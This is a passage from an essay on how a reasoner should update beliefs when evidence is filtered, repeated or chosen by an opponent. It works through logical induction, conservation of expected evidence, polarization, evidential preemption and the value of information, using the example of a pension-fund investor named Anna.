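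Her credence also converges to a single value that depends on which statements she eventually hears but not on their order. Nature is almost certain to announce either C or its negation before any of the very rare statements in the urn. A theorem that connects C to one of these rare statements therefore hardly affects her credence in C, and the troll can use only a finite number of common statements.

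Her protection is weak, though. The chances in the urn add up to 1, so at most fifty conjectures can each have a 1% chance for themselves and another 1% for their negations. As one reader pointed out, the limits for all but a finite number of statements are so wide that they hardly matter in practice. The troll can still move her credence in these statements a long way, although he can't keep swinging it forever.

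She also can't learn from patterns. Even if the troll shows her a thousand theorems that count against C, she never concludes that he is hostile to C, and she still expects the next announcement to come from the same urn. Because she checks only for contradictions that simple logic can detect, she may also give some credence to combinations of statements that can't all be true.

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to fix the inability to learn. In this version, the mathematician also considers randomly chosen programs that accept or reject possible announcements. She discards any program that takes too long or would have rejected something already announced, so the rules that true theorems follow should survive and gain influence. But Appel found that a rule can end up rejecting both a statement and its negation, so that announcing either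 one would eliminate it. The mathematician would then expect a rule that had always held to stop holding one day, and Appel left this problem open.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) instead treats a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner who is 60% sure of the claim will buy or sell shares in it at 60 cents. She is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a program can compute reasonably quickly would make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard.

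A troll can't swing such a reasoner's credence back and forth forever. If he could keep pushing the price of C below 40 cents and then above 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one, and make at least 20 cents each time. The trader's profits would grow without limit, which the standard rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every statement converges, and that the final prices obey the rules of probability. These results hold for any order of proofs that a program could generate, so they cover a troll who follows a program.

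But the standard still allows a trader to make any finite profit, however large. A trader who makes 20 cents per swing would need 5,000 swings to earn $1,000, and a logical inductor could go through all of them before her credence settled. She also can't, in general, calculate how long she has to wait. If she could, she could wait until each statement's price was close to its final value and check whether it was above 50 cents. That would separate provable statements from refutable ones, which, as we have seen, no program can do.

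Eisenstat's mathematician has a guarantee that applies every day, but it is usually very weak. A logical inductor learns patterns far better but has no guarantee for any particular day, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Can a listener fully model the speaker?

Anna corrected for her opponent's selection by working out how he would choose what to show her. In 2020, Demski argued that there is a limit to how well any listener can do this. He considered a listener who hears a speaker make mathematical claims one after another, and assumed the following:

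- A program could calculate the listener's credences, and they respect simple logic.
- She believes that the speaker is honest, so if he claims something, she takes it to be true.
- She considers every program that the speaker might be following, and can become confident in the right one once it has predicted his claims well.

Suppose the speaker is listing all the theorems of arithmetic. After hearing enough of them, the listener becomes more than 50% sure that he is following a program that lists every theorem and nothing else. For any given theorem, she must then be more than 50% sure that he will eventually claim it and, since she thinks he is honest, that it is true. But then her credences would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which is impossible. So no listener can satisfy all of these assumptions.

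One reader asked why the listener couldn't be right about the speaker's program but wrong about what it will list. She might be 99% sure, for example, that he will deny a theorem he will in fact assert. Demski replied that Bayesian theory doesn't allow this, because it treats people as logically omniscient.

One reader concluded that the argument isn't really about selective speakers, because you can't fully predict anyone, honest or not, whose future claims would take more computing power to work out than you have. Another thought each assumption was harmless alone and the trouble came from combining them. Demski conceded that it would be better to present the argument as a limit on how far anyone could improve Eisenstat's construction, though he still thought it raised a problem for the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence.

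The first reader's objection seems right to me in substance, and it makes the result less worrying for Anna.

She assumed only that her opponent would look for unfavorable facts and show her the ones he found. This rough model didn't require her to know all those facts or predict every word he would say.

### A source that answers every attack

A listener's model of the speaker can also go wrong because she learned it from the speaker. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, give the example of a reporter who asks why a senator hasn't commented on a story about undisclosed gifts. An aide replies that the senator has declared every gift he received. People who trust the senator take the reply as a denial, while people who don't trust him take it as an evasion. When the aide refuses to say more, both groups feel they were right.

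*When learning becomes impossible* (Asher and Hunter, 2022) models a reader who can learn about a subject only from what others report. She starts out 60% sure that a news source is trustworthy. She gives each new installment a probability of 80% if the source is trustworthy and 20% if it isn't, so each one multiplies her odds that the source is trustworthy by 4. Three installments raise her confidence to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. Asher and Hunter point out that this can happen even if the source only repeats itself.

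A careful reader wouldn't treat repetition as evidence that a source is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy source would repeat itself too. But people tend to find familiar sources more credible, and the model describes what happens if they update their beliefs this way.

The reader also assumes her source covers everything important, so the more she trusts it, the more she doubts anything it leaves out or contradicts. As her trust approaches certainty, her credence in rival reports approaches zero, and she can no longer learn from them. Asher and Hunter call this interpretive blindness.

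She could try to protect herself by checking the source's predictions, or whether other sources agree with it. But the people behind the source can criticize these tests too. Asher and Hunter call testimony argumentatively complete if its authors can answer every report that disagrees with it and every standard that would count against it. They proved that, under their assumptions, such testimony also defeats these checks.

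They then imagine an investigator who offers the reader reasons to trust a rival source. The reader follows the seemingly sensible rule of accepting a proposal only if she has no argument against it. Her source gives her a new argument against each proposal, so the investigator has no strategy that is sure to persuade her. The investigator can't even establish that she will never be persuaded, since after any number of refusals she might still accept the next proposal.

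Asher and Hunter propose that a reader discount a source's attacks on its rivals. If she is 60% confident in her source and 40% confident in a rival, she shouldn't let the source's criticism reduce her confidence in the rival to zero. She can then keep learning from both, provided she starts discounting before she is nearly certain of her source. Their evidence that real people are stuck in this way is anecdotal, such as reports of people dying of Covid who still denied having it. They acknowledge that some people leave such groups, often for reasons unrelated to arguments.

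If the trustees of Anna's fund reply to every objection, good or bad, she learns nothing from the mere fact that they replied to the journal's objection. She also should not hold their readiness to reply against them, because people who are right can have an answer to every objection too, as astronomers do to every argument that the earth is flat.

### What carries over to ordinary arguments

A columnist who attacks the pension fund every week can shift Anna's credence roughly as the troll shifts the mathematician's. If she gives each column a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 against her view, fifty of them will take her from 80% to 3%. But she could have predicted in January that he would write fifty columns, whatever the state of the fund, so they should change her credence only if they are better or worse than she expected.

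Anna can also check whether an argument leaves out a premise it needs. Suppose the columnist writes that if the fund is sound, its managers must have beaten the market nine years in a row. This sounds damaging until she learns that they did. Similarly, the troll's proof of "if C, then T" loses its effect once the mathematician learns that T is true.

Better still, Anna can pick twenty entries in the accounts at random and ask both sides to explain them, so that neither side controls what she sees. Eisenstat's fixed limits are harder for her to copy. She could decide never to let one columnist lower her confidence below 50%, but she would need a reason for that figure, and the limit would be a mistake if he produced a signed confession from the fund's treasurer.

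Some of the mathematical results don't apply to Anna. The troll can swing a credence forever only because some statements of arithmetic can never be proved or refuted. Anna will eventually find out whether the fund paid its pensions. The troll also needs to know the mathematician's exact credences and have an endless supply of theorems, but the columnist can only guess at Anna's credences. The accounts also contain a limited number of facts, so he will probably start to repeat himself after a few months.

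Anna is worse off than the mathematician in one way, though. The troll never lies, but the columnist can invent a figure or hide a false step in an argument too long for her to check, and correcting for selection won't reveal either.

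## Checking what the belief already takes into account

Anna's 80% may already allow for objections like the journal's. If it does, and she lowers her confidence again now that one has appeared, she counts the same objection twice. To avoid this, she has to work out how far her 80% already allowed for such an objection.

### Expected and unexpected objections

Anna has already used the rule that a credence must equal the average of the credences that might replace it. Yudkowsky called this rule conservation of expected evidence, and his essay of that name begins with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took an accused woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but it also took her calm as proof, since witches supposedly put on a bold front. If fear is evidence of guilt, calm has to be evidence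 of innocence.

For Anna, the rule looks like this:

credence now = P(objection) × credence after an objection + P(no objection) × credence after none

Suppose she had thought an objection 90% likely, and would have raised her credence from 80% to 95% if none had appeared. Then 0.8 = 0.9 × (credence after an objection) + 0.1 × 0.95, so her credence after an objection is about 78%. If she had instead thought an objection only 10% likely, and would have raised her credence to 85% if none had appeared, the same calculation gives 35%.

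| Chance she gave to an objection | Credence if none had appeared | Credence now that one has | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 78% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 85% | 35% | 7.4 |

In the top row, a 10% chance of rising 15 points balances a 90% chance of falling 1.7 points. In the bottom row, a 90% chance of rising 5 points balances a 10% chance of falling 45 points.

If Anna thought an objection was 90% likely, seeing it can't lower her confidence in the fund below 77.8%, even if its absence would have made her certain that the fund was fine. An objection she thought unlikely can lower her confidence much further, but it may not change it at all. Perhaps she gave it a 10% chance only because the journal rarely writes about pensions. In that case, her confidence would have stayed at 80% if the objection hadn't appeared, and it should also stay there if it does.

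So Anna has to ask both how surprised she is by the objection and what she would have thought if the year had passed without one. If a year without objections wouldn't have made her more confident, she can't now count the objection against her belief. The second question is hard to answer honestly afterward, and Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for scientists to write down their predictions in advance.

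A person can follow the rule and still predict which way their beliefs will probably change, though some people take the rule to forbid this. Demski corrects that reading in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). Someone who is nearly sure of a universal law can expect to be slightly surer tomorrow, because they will probably see no counterexample. The small chance of a large drop in confidence balances the likely small gain. In the bottom row, Anna could likewise have been 90% sure that her credence was about to go up.

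Demski also points out that the alternative to observing something is failing to observe it, which is different from observing its opposite. If Anna's colleague hadn't mentioned an objection, he would probably have said nothing about the fund, rather than telling her that the journal had found nothing wrong with it. In the worked example at the start, Anna had a 36% chance of hearing of an objection, and hearing of one brings her confidence to 67%. If she wrongly assumes that she would otherwise have heard that the journal had found nothing wrong, which would have brought her confidence to 95%, she will instead calculate a drop to 53%.

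### Beliefs in storage

These calculations assume that Anna knows what went into her 80%, but people often don't know what went into their beliefs. Yudkowsky guesses in *Cached Thoughts* that most human thinking consists of looking up stored answers, as a computer does when it caches earlier results to avoid repeating the work. He recalls a story about a man whose know-it-all neighbor once said that the best way to remove a chimney was to knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks above to drop, knock those out, and repeat until the chimney was gone. Years later the man tried it, and it went badly. The neighbor knew little about chimneys, and Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have been more critical of the idea if he had thought of it himself.

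People still need stored conclusions, or cached beliefs. Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people generally don't keep track of their reasons, because doing so would clutter their minds with things they will never need again. He concluded that someone may keep a belief whose basis they have forgotten, unless they come to think the basis was bad. The drawback, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Cached thought* notes, is that people may keep a belief long after the evidence should have changed it.

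Suppose Anna and her brother Paul are both 80% sure that the fund is fine. Two years ago Anna read a complaint that the accounts assume too high a rate of return, and she cut her credence from 90% to 80% because of it. Paul has never looked at the accounts, but he has heard their father call the fund safe at dozens of family dinners. If the journal's objection is only the complaint Anna read, she should stay at 80%. Paul hasn't allowed for it, so he should drop, perhaps to 67%. He might also notice that he has only heard one man's opinion many times, and that 80% was too high to begin with.

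The two beliefs may feel exactly alike to the people who hold them. A few questions can help to tell them apart:

- Could you state the objection in a way that its author would accept?
- Do you remember ever becoming less confident because of it?
- Who gave you the conclusion, and would you ask that person about this subject today?
- If the idea had occurred to you for the first time this morning, what would you check?
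- Has anything changed since you last looked, such as a new set of accounts?

If Harman is right about how little people store, someone who examined the objection carefully may still fail the first two. A person who can't remember whether their belief already accounts for the objection can average the two possible confidence levels. If Anna thinks there is an even chance that her 80% already allows for the objection, and would otherwise drop to 67%, she should end up at about 73%.

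### Answering new objections with old reasons

When people hear a new objection, they often go back over the reasons they already had. Yudkowsky gives an example in *One Argument Against An Army*. The imaginary country of Freedonia suspects its neighbor Sylvania of aiming meteors at its cities, for three reasons: the meteors fell near the border, there was odd activity on the Sylvanian stock market beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about heavenly vengeance. Someone objects that Sylvania earns billions from trade with Freedonia. A believer recites the three reasons, decides that they outweigh the one objection, and keeps believing. When someone else objects that Sylvania has no space program, the believer weighs the same three reasons against that objection alone and reaches the same conclusion. After answering a hundred objections this way, the believer is more confident than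 before.

To illustrate the mistake with numbers, suppose Anna began at even odds on the pension fund and had two independent reasons to trust it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in its favor. Her odds are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. She next hears several independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 against the fund.

| Objections heard | Everything counted once | Each objection weighed alone against her old reasons | Old reasons counted again every time |
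|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 97% |

In the third column, Anna forgets each objection before she hears the next, so their effects never accumulate. In the last column, each objection halves her odds, but she also counts the same two reasons again, which multiplies her odds by 4, so every objection makes her more confident.

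Going back to the old reasons isn't always a mistake. Anna might reread the accounts and notice a reserve she missed before, which would be new evidence. But the reasons that took her to 80% give her no further support.

She can also count her own belief twice when she judges her critics. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022), the philosopher Endre Begby argues that it can be rational to trust people less because they disagree with you. If you are 80% sure of a claim, you can't consistently consider someone who denies it as well placed to judge it as someone who accepts it.

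This is correct, but the order of the steps matters. Suppose a local economist says that the fund will fail. Anna had thought he was equally likely to be a good judge of funds, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. His verdict should change both of her opinions at once. Her credence that the fund is fine should drop from 80% to 63%, and her credence that he is a good judge from 50% to 34%. If she first lowers her credence that he is a good judge to 34% and then updates on his verdict, her credence that the fund is fine drops only to about 70%, because she has used her 80% twice, once to discredit him and again as her starting point.

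Begby goes further and argues that disagreement can make you more confident. If certain people repeatedly oppose you, you may come to think that they are right less often than chance, and then their opposition supports your view. This is mathematically possible. Suppose Anna had thought the economist equally likely to be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. His disagreement about the fund would leave her 80% sure of her view, but it would cut her credence that he is usually right to 26%. If he then opposed her on an unrelated matter of which she was also 80% sure, she should become 90% sure of it.

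However, anyone who is wrong 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as useful as an expert, since you can believe the opposite of what they say. There can't be many such people in pension finance. Critics who are merely ignorant would be right about half the time, so their opposition should not change Anna's belief.

### Why unwelcome evidence gets a closer look

Anna's 80% also depends on how hard she looked at the evidence on each side. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper took people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder and gave them all the same studies, some on each side. Afterward the two groups were further apart than before. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, points to evidence that participants had paid more attention to the studies they disliked than to the ones they liked, and that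 many of the flaws they found were real.

He describes two ways this extra attention can move people's beliefs further apart. People who doubt a conclusion search harder for mistakes in the argument for it, so they are more likely to find any that exist. They also search harder for other explanations of the facts. If one state has the death penalty and a lower murder rate than its neighbor, a believer in deterrence may look no further. A skeptic will ask what else differs between the two states, and may find another good explanation for the lower rate. The skeptic should then give deterrence less credit for the difference than the believer does, even though both have the same figures.

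Kelly thinks both habits can be reasonable, and illustrates this with two versions of Cebes, who talks with Socrates in one of Plato's dialogues. Cebes is confident that people don't have immortal souls, and Socrates gives him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw. This is roughly the reasoning behind the dogmatism paradox, discussed in the next section. In the other version, his suspicion leads him to study the argument until he finds an equivocation in it. His prior belief explains why he looked, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason if someone who believed in immortal souls had found it.

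Kelly treats how long to spend on an argument as a practical question, and the answer may depend on whether you have a plane to catch. Scientists spend far more time on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and few people consider this unreasonable.

But Kelly doesn't accept that a well-founded belief entitles someone to give contrary studies less weight, as Lord, Ross and Lepper had suggested. If it did, two people who saw the same evidence in a different order could end up with opposite views, because each would discount whatever came second. Scrutinizing contrary studies more closely can produce a similar split, but Kelly thinks that case is different because one person then knows about a flaw or a rival explanation that the other has missed.

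Even so, Kelly thinks people should correct for the habit once they know they have it. He compares it to hearing about a man named Leopold from a single informant, who passes on everything bad about him and nothing good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn what your informant is doing, but then you have to adjust. A long-held belief filters a person's own evidence in a similar way. Kelly's advice applies especially to a belief picked up in childhood for poor reasons and defended ever since with better ones, since the person may have accumulated the better reasons only because they already held the belief.

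Suppose Anna has read ten reports that favor the fund and ten that don't, and that four in each group contain a serious mistake. She reads the unfavorable ones closely and catches 80% of their mistakes, but she skims the favorable ones and catches only 20%. On average, she will be left with 9.2 favorable reports and 6.8 unfavorable ones. About 35% of the favorable reports she keeps will be flawed, compared with 12% of the unfavorable ones. If she read all twenty closely, she would keep an average of 6.8 on each side. If she doesn't have time for that, she should at least correct for her uneven checking by giving more weight to each unfavorable report she kept than to each favorable one.

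Conservation of expected evidence supports the same conclusion. If Anna can predict that her reading habits will make her more confident on average, whatever the state of the fund, then the extra confidence isn't a response to the fund. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst observes that standard Bayesian assumptions make such predictable polarization irrational, and he defends its rationality by rejecting those assumptions. Begby sees less conflict with the standard theory. On his account, a credence of 80% already includes a forecast of what future evidence will show, so someone who holds it can expect the evidence to keep supporting them. That would explain why Anna, like Demski's believer in a universal law, expects her confidence to rise more often than it falls, but it wouldn't justify her in expecting it to rise on average.

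### Reasons that come easily to mind

Anna's confidence may also depend on which reasons she happens to remember. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) with questions that had two possible answers. People are often overconfident on such questions, meaning they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. In one experiment, participants listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing, which brought their confidence much closer to their accuracy. In another, participants chose an answer first and then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Only writing down contradicting reasons brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

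This result makes sense if the participants had already taken the supporting reasons into account when they chose their answers, so that only a contrary reason gave them something new to consider. The result suggests that Anna should try to think of an objection herself before she decides how much she had already taken into account when she arrived at 80%.

Trying to think of many alternatives can have the opposite effect. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. The people asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. They seem to have taken the difficulty of listing ten as a sign that there were few real alternatives.

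In a 2018 meta-analysis, Evan Weingarten and J. Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 experiments in which people listed a few or many examples and then made a judgment. They found a medium-sized effect on average. The effect is probably real but smaller than the published studies imply, since publication bias may account for up to a third of it. In the standard experiments, the feeling of ease or difficulty explained only about a third to a half of the effect, so something else probably contributes too.

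If Anna quickly thinks of two objections and then gets stuck, she has learned something about her memory and her knowledge of pensions, but very little about the fund. That is even less than she learned from the single searcher who went through the accounts and found nothing.

### Warnings that opponents will disagree

Speakers sometimes warn listeners about an objection before they hear it. One of the fund's trustees might tell Anna, "Actuaries will say the money is running out, but I'm telling you the fund is fine." Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, argues that such a warning can change how she should rationally respond when she later hears from the actuaries. He acknowledges that speakers can abuse such warnings, and he calls one form of this abuse "epistemic grooming". But he thinks the warnings can also help people with limited time and knowledge work through complicated evidence.

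He argues that if Anna is justified in believing the trustee about the fund, she must also be justified in thinking that the trustee has weighed the evidence properly. She then seems to have equal reason to believe the trustee when he implies that he has already taken the actuaries' objections into account.

Begby also gives a Bayesian argument, which the philosopher Tim Butzer (2024) quotes in *Against Evidential Preemption*. Other things being equal, the less probable a piece of evidence is, the more it can change a belief. The trustee's warning makes the objection more probable, so Anna should change her belief less when she hears it.

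That is true when the objection arrives, but it leaves out the effect of the warning. In the worked example, Anna's credence would be 67% if she heard of an objection and 87.5% if she heard of none. Suppose the trustee's warning convinces her that there is a 90% chance of an objection and gives her no other information. Her credence should immediately become 0.9 × 67% + 0.1 × 87.5%, or about 69%. When the objection appears, her credence drops only from 69% to 67%. Begby predicts this small effect, but she ends up with the same credence she would have had without the warning.

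Butzer makes this reply without the numbers. He thinks the warning affects only the point at which Anna should take the disagreement into account. He adds that such a warning can make the speaker less credible. If you ask a stranger the time and she answers, "Other people may tell you it's four, but I say it's two," you should trust her less than if she had just said two.

Begby had anticipated this kind of example. He says that nobody expects people to disagree about the time, and that there is no obvious reason why others would get it wrong. Warnings work best where everyone already expects opponents to mislead, as in politics. Butzer therefore imagines asking a passerby whether the US Supreme Court was right to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its earlier ruling on abortion. The passerby says that others will defend the decision but that the Court should have respected precedent. If the next person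 defends the decision, it would be absurd to ignore him just because she predicted the disagreement.

If a professor of constitutional law gave you the same warning, you might reasonably disregard what you heard at the bar that evening. Butzer attributes this to your trusting the professor more than the people at the bar, which you would have done without the warning. The warning would not give you a reason to disregard an equally eminent professor who disagreed.

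Kelly also criticized Begby, in a 2024 article that Butzer discusses. He imagined two experts, Smith and Jones, each ready to warn you against the other, and a coin toss that decides which of them you see first. If the first warning justified discounting the second expert, the coin toss would determine what you ought to believe. Begby agreed that the warning has no force in that case, but replied that it is most defensible when you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Without the warning, you might then have taken Jones for a sincere and credible witness and become less confident.

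Butzer answers that Smith has now told you that an apparently credible person disagrees with him, and you should take that into account immediately. The effect may be small if you know Smith is an expert, but he can't remove it by mentioning the disagreement himself.

If the trustee has read the objection and checked it against the accounts, his verdict would be more useful to Anna than a warning. It would give her further evidence, as long as it depends on what he found. Suppose an independent actuary has a 90% chance of telling her that the objection fails if the accounts don't rule out her view, and a 15% chance if they do. If hearing of the objection lowered her confidence from 80% to 67%, hearing from the actuary that it fails should raise it to 84%. This is higher than her original 80% because the actuary's report also reduces the doubts she had about the accounts before anyone objected.

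## Deciding whether to examine the argument

Suppose nobody has checked the journal's objection for Anna. Hearing of it has lowered her confidence in the fund from 80% to 67%, and she now has to decide whether to read the article, which is long and full of actuarial notation.

### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that people who want the best expected outcome never lose by looking at free evidence before they decide. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

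Suppose the evidence could turn out in several ways, and call each possible result e. Let U(act | e) be how good an act would be, on average, if the result were e. Good compared two quantities:

value of looking first = sum over e of P(e) × [the highest U(act | e) of any act]

value of choosing now = the highest, for any act, of [sum over e of P(e) × U(act | e)]

If you examine the argument before acting, you can choose the best act for each possible result instead of one act for all of them. You could still choose the act you would have chosen without looking, whatever the result, so examining the argument can't be worse on average. It is strictly better unless one act is best for every result.

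Suppose Anna will lose $30,000 if the fund fails, and she can insure against the whole loss for $12,000. With a 67% chance that the fund survives, going without insurance costs her $10,000 on average, so she would not buy it. Now suppose she could find out for certain whether the accounts rule out her view by reading the article. On the earlier figures, there is a 25% chance that they do, in which case she would buy the insurance. Otherwise the fund has only a one-in-nine chance of failing, because of hidden trouble, and going without insurance costs her $3,333 on average. Her average cost if she reads the article is therefore 0.25 × $12,000 + 0.75 × $3,333 = $5,500. This is $4,500 less than if she doesn't read it, so she should read it if the time and fees are worth less than that to her.

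If the insurance cost only $2,000, she would buy it whatever the article contained, so she could make this decision without reading it. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make your actions depend on the answer to a question. They argue that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that.

### Readers who can't trust their own reactions

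Good assumed that people will respond correctly to what they learn. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that they also have to be certain of this beforehand. He imagines a prisoner who has good reason not to look at evidence, because he believes his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

Actuarial articles may convince Anna whether they are right or wrong. If she knows this and allows for it, reading the article is useless but harmless. She will find it convincing, remember that she would have found it convincing even if it were wrong, and stay at 67%. Good's theorem still holds, because the value of the evidence is exactly zero. But if she forgets her weakness while she is reading, she will become sure that the fund is failing and buy the insurance. She will then pay $12,000 instead of an average of $10,000,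 so reading the free article will cost her $2,000 on average.

Even a modest risk of overreacting can be enough reason to avoid information. In an example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, a gambler can choose to watch one flip of a coin with an unknown bias before betting on the next. If the first flip is heads, the second has a 2/3 chance of being heads. Someone who reacts correctly will bet $1 on heads at even odds and gain 33 cents on average. Someone who overreacts will be 90% sure of heads and may take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. (At exactly 90% the two bets look equally good, so Neth's gambler needs to be slightly surer than that to prefer the larger one.) The larger bet loses $2 on average. A gambler who sees more than a one-in-seven chance of overreacting should therefore refuse to watch the first flip, even if she would have reacted correctly.

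Neth thinks the same reasoning can justify grading papers without seeing the students' names, or refusing to listen to a manipulative person who tells only the truth. How high the risk of misjudging evidence must be to justify avoiding it depends on the stakes. If Anna would either judge the article perfectly or panic and buy the insurance, she should read it unless the chance that she panics is above 69%.

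### Rival ancient histories

Most people don't know how often bad arguments convince them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how he found out. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

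He escaped by reading other unorthodox authors. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and others to a lost Ice Age civilization or to giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe archaeology professors. He now refuses to change his mind about the subject however good an argument sounds, and calls this "epistemic learned helplessness".

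People can estimate their own false-alarm rate by reading rival theories, even if they don't know which theory is right. If five incompatible histories all convince a reader, at least four of them are false. Anna could try this by reading one article that predicts the money will run out in 2035, another that predicts 2051, and a third that predicts a large surplus. If all three convince her, she shouldn't put much weight on her reaction to the journal's argument.

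Alexander defends his policy in Bayesian terms. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, then being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the credence he had before. This reasoning is right, but it doesn't justify his refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. If he gave Velikovsky a 2% chance of being right before reading the book, he should still give him 2% afterward.

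In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also titled *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one reader warned that people known as easy to persuade attract unsavory characters. The easily persuaded then hear more bad arguments from skilled persuaders, which raises their false-alarm rate further. Another reader objected that a ratio of 1 only reflects ignorance of a subject, and that people can learn to judge arguments better.

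### When the rates differ

The ratio is 1 only if the two rates are exactly equal. Suppose Anna would find the article convincing 90% of the time if the fund will fail and 60% of the time if it is fine. She is a poor judge, but being convinced now has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Her odds that the fund is fine, which were 2 to 1 after she heard of the objection, should fall to 1.33 to 1, a credence of 57%. If the article fails to convince her, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and her credence should rise to 89%. Because Anna is so easy to persuade, finding the article unconvincing is stronger evidence than finding it convincing.

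If Anna adopted Alexander's policy here, she would stay at 67% and go without insurance even after the article had convinced her. But in that case the chance that the fund will fail is 43%, so going without insurance costs her $12,857 on average, more than its $12,000 price. The table compares four kinds of reader, excluding the cost of reading.

| How Anna reacts to the article | Average cost to her | Value of reading |
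|---|---|---|
| She learns for certain whether the accounts rule out her view | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| It convinces her at rates of 90% and 60%, and she allows for this | $9,400 | $600 |
| It convinces her equally often either way, and she allows for this | $10,000 | $0 |
| It always convinces her, and she believes it completely | $12,000 | −$2,000 |

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and reserves helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people would be right to apply it much more widely, since politicians and crooked businessmen could otherwise talk them into anything. He is also glad that some people never learn it, because only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

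### The dogmatism paradox

Alexander ignores certain arguments because he distrusts his own judgment. The dogmatism paradox, which philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke, is an argument for ignoring them out of confidence instead. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Then any evidence that he didn't steal it must be misleading, since it points to something false. You should disregard evidence that you know is misleading. So it seems you may ignore in advance any evidence that might turn up in Tom's favor.

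Gilbert Harman argued in 1973, in a passage Fantl quotes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, that getting evidence against something you know can change what you know, even if you knew beforehand that any such evidence would be misleading. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. If a good witness then says that Tom was in another city, you may no longer know that he stole it, and then you no longer know that the witness is wrong.

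An example with numbers shows why the argument was tempting. Suppose you are 98% sure that Tom is guilty, and that a witness would clear him 40% of the time if he is innocent and 2% of the time if he is guilty. The chance that he is innocent and a witness clears him is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, so you can be 99.2% sure that no witness will correctly clear him. But that is mainly because you don't expect a witness to clear him. If one does, the likelihood ratio is 20 in favor of innocence, and your credence that Tom is guilty falls to 71%. That is also your credence that the witness is wrong, so you can no longer rely on the 99.2%.

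### Knowing without being able to answer

Fantl doesn't reject Harman's answer, but he thinks people often still know something after meeting an argument against it that they can't refute. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent a reasonable time on it, find every step compelling and can't show where it goes wrong. Zeno's arguments that nothing moves may be like this, but people still know that things move. Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial subjects. Someone with no training in statistics may know that psychic powers don't exist even if they can't find a flaw in a statistical analysis that purports to show they do.

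His case depends on what you should have expected. Clever people try to build arguments against almost any controversial claim, often with methods that outsiders can't check. If you know such a claim, you know it even though someone could easily show you an argument against it that you couldn't fault. So it shouldn't surprise you much when someone does. The evidence about Tom was different, because a good witness in his favor would have been surprising.

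Fantl puts this in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(misleading | seems flawless) = P(misleading) × P(seems flawless | misleading) ÷ P(seems flawless)

If misleading arguments of this kind are as likely to seem flawless to you as any others, the two probabilities on the right cancel, and you should be as sure as before that the argument is misleading. Fantl reasons that if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't be willing to lose confidence because of it, even if you can't find the flaw. He calls this unwillingness being closed-minded toward an argument.

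Oddly, this means amateurs can sometimes keep knowledge that experts would lose. An expert who can't find a flaw in an argument has reason to worry, because she usually finds one when it is there. Fantl also notes that people tend to see imaginary flaws in sound arguments against their views. If you would probably have found fault with an argument even if it were sound, finding fault with it should reassure you very little.

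As with Pat's belief in behaviorism, much depends on how strong the belief was to begin with. Fantl also has to explain why people should distrust their reaction to the other side's argument without distrusting their own evidence equally. He answers that their own evidence may be easier for them to judge. A retired teacher who can see last month's payment on her bank statement may dismiss a clever argument that the fund stopped paying in the spring. Anna isn't in this position, because she based her view on the fund's accounts. If she can't judge an actuary's article about them, she should also wonder how well she read them.

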